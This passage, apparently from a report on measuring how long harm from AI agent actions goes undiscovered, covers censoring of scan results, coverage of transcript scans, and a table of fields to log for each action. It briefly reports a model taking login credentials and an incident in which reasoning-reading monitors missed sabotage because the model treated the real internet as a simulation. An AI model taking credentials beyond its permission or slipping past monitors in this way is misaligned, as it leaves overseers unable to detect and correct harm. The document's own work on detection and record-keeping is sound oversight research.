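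An operator can avoid the problem by analysing scans separately from everyday discovery. Suppose the supplier's agent makes 1,000 changes on one day, staff discover harm from five of them within 60 days, and a scan on day 60 finds harm from another 15. To estimate how quickly staff find harm without scans, the supplier should censor all 995 remaining changes on day 60. Censoring only the 15 would keep 980 changes in follow-up after the scan had found no harm from them, and later discoveries among those would be unusually rare. To estimate the cumulative incidence of discovery under present arrangements, including the scan, the supplier should count all 20 as discoveries.

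The scan also measures unnoticed harm, which everyday discovery cannot. By day 60, at least 15 of the 995 changes, or 1.5%, had done harm that nobody had noticed. This is a minimum because scans miss some harm. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because the list of transcripts was incomplete, so a scan's coverage matters as much as its accuracy.

Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence. With so few incidents, the exact 95% interval for the share of such incidents that the search would catch runs from 40% to 100%. That interval also assumes that the incidents were independent, which they may not have been, since all four happened in test environments from the same supplier.

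A scan can also miss a particular kind of case. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet it was using as a simulation. If the tool used for a scan has a similar weakness, repeating the scan will not find the cases it missed. Planting test harms of several kinds, as suggested earlier for clerks, would better show what a scan misses.

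### What to record for each action

Better incident reports would help, but they would not solve the main problem, which is that the records include only discovered cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so even perfect compliance would leave the same right truncation. Bouke recommends that every incident report give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. With these, analysts could at least apply the reverse-time method to discovery instead of disclosure.

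Investigators also need enough evidence to trace harm to an action. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. They note that public incident databases usually lack this information because reporting is voluntary and the information can be sensitive. They want to explain why incidents happen, which requires detailed records of a few cases. Estimating the time to discovery requires records of every action, including those that seem harmless, but each record can be much less detailed.

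Operators should keep old findings when they revise them. OpenAI told Services Australia in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Stanciuc wrote in an article of 29 September that the model took login credentials. If a new finding replaces the old one, nobody can later tell when people recognised each part of the harm.

The table below lists the fields that the methods in this and earlier sections require. The example is another wrong merge from 3 March. The customer closed the account on day 40, the supplier erased the records on day 130, and nobody discovered the harm.

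| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action, and the batch or rule behind it | Merge 212, rule "same name" | Allows for errors that affect many actions at once |
| Agent version and safeguards in force | Version 4, no confirmation | Comparing safeguards and periods |
| Time of execution, with time zone | 3 March, 14:05 UTC | Starts the clock |
| Date on which tracking began | 3 March | Delayed entry |
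| Type and size of the change | Customer record, 6 fields | Adjusting for differences between actions |
| Every check: date, method, result, and how the action was chosen | 30 April, inspection by a clerk, no harm found, random 1 in 5 | Interval censoring, scans and weighting of samples |
| Date of the harm, if known | Unknown | Separates harm from discovery |
| Discovery: earliest and latest possible date, and how it happened | None | The event being timed |
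| Every ending: date, reason, and whether evidence remained | 12 April, account closed, customer moved house, records kept; 11 July, records erased | Separates competing events from censoring |
| Last date on which a discovery would have been recorded | 11 July | End of follow-up |
| Dates of notification and public disclosure | None | Keeps disclosure separate from discovery |
| Every revision, with its date | None | Preserves what people knew at each point |
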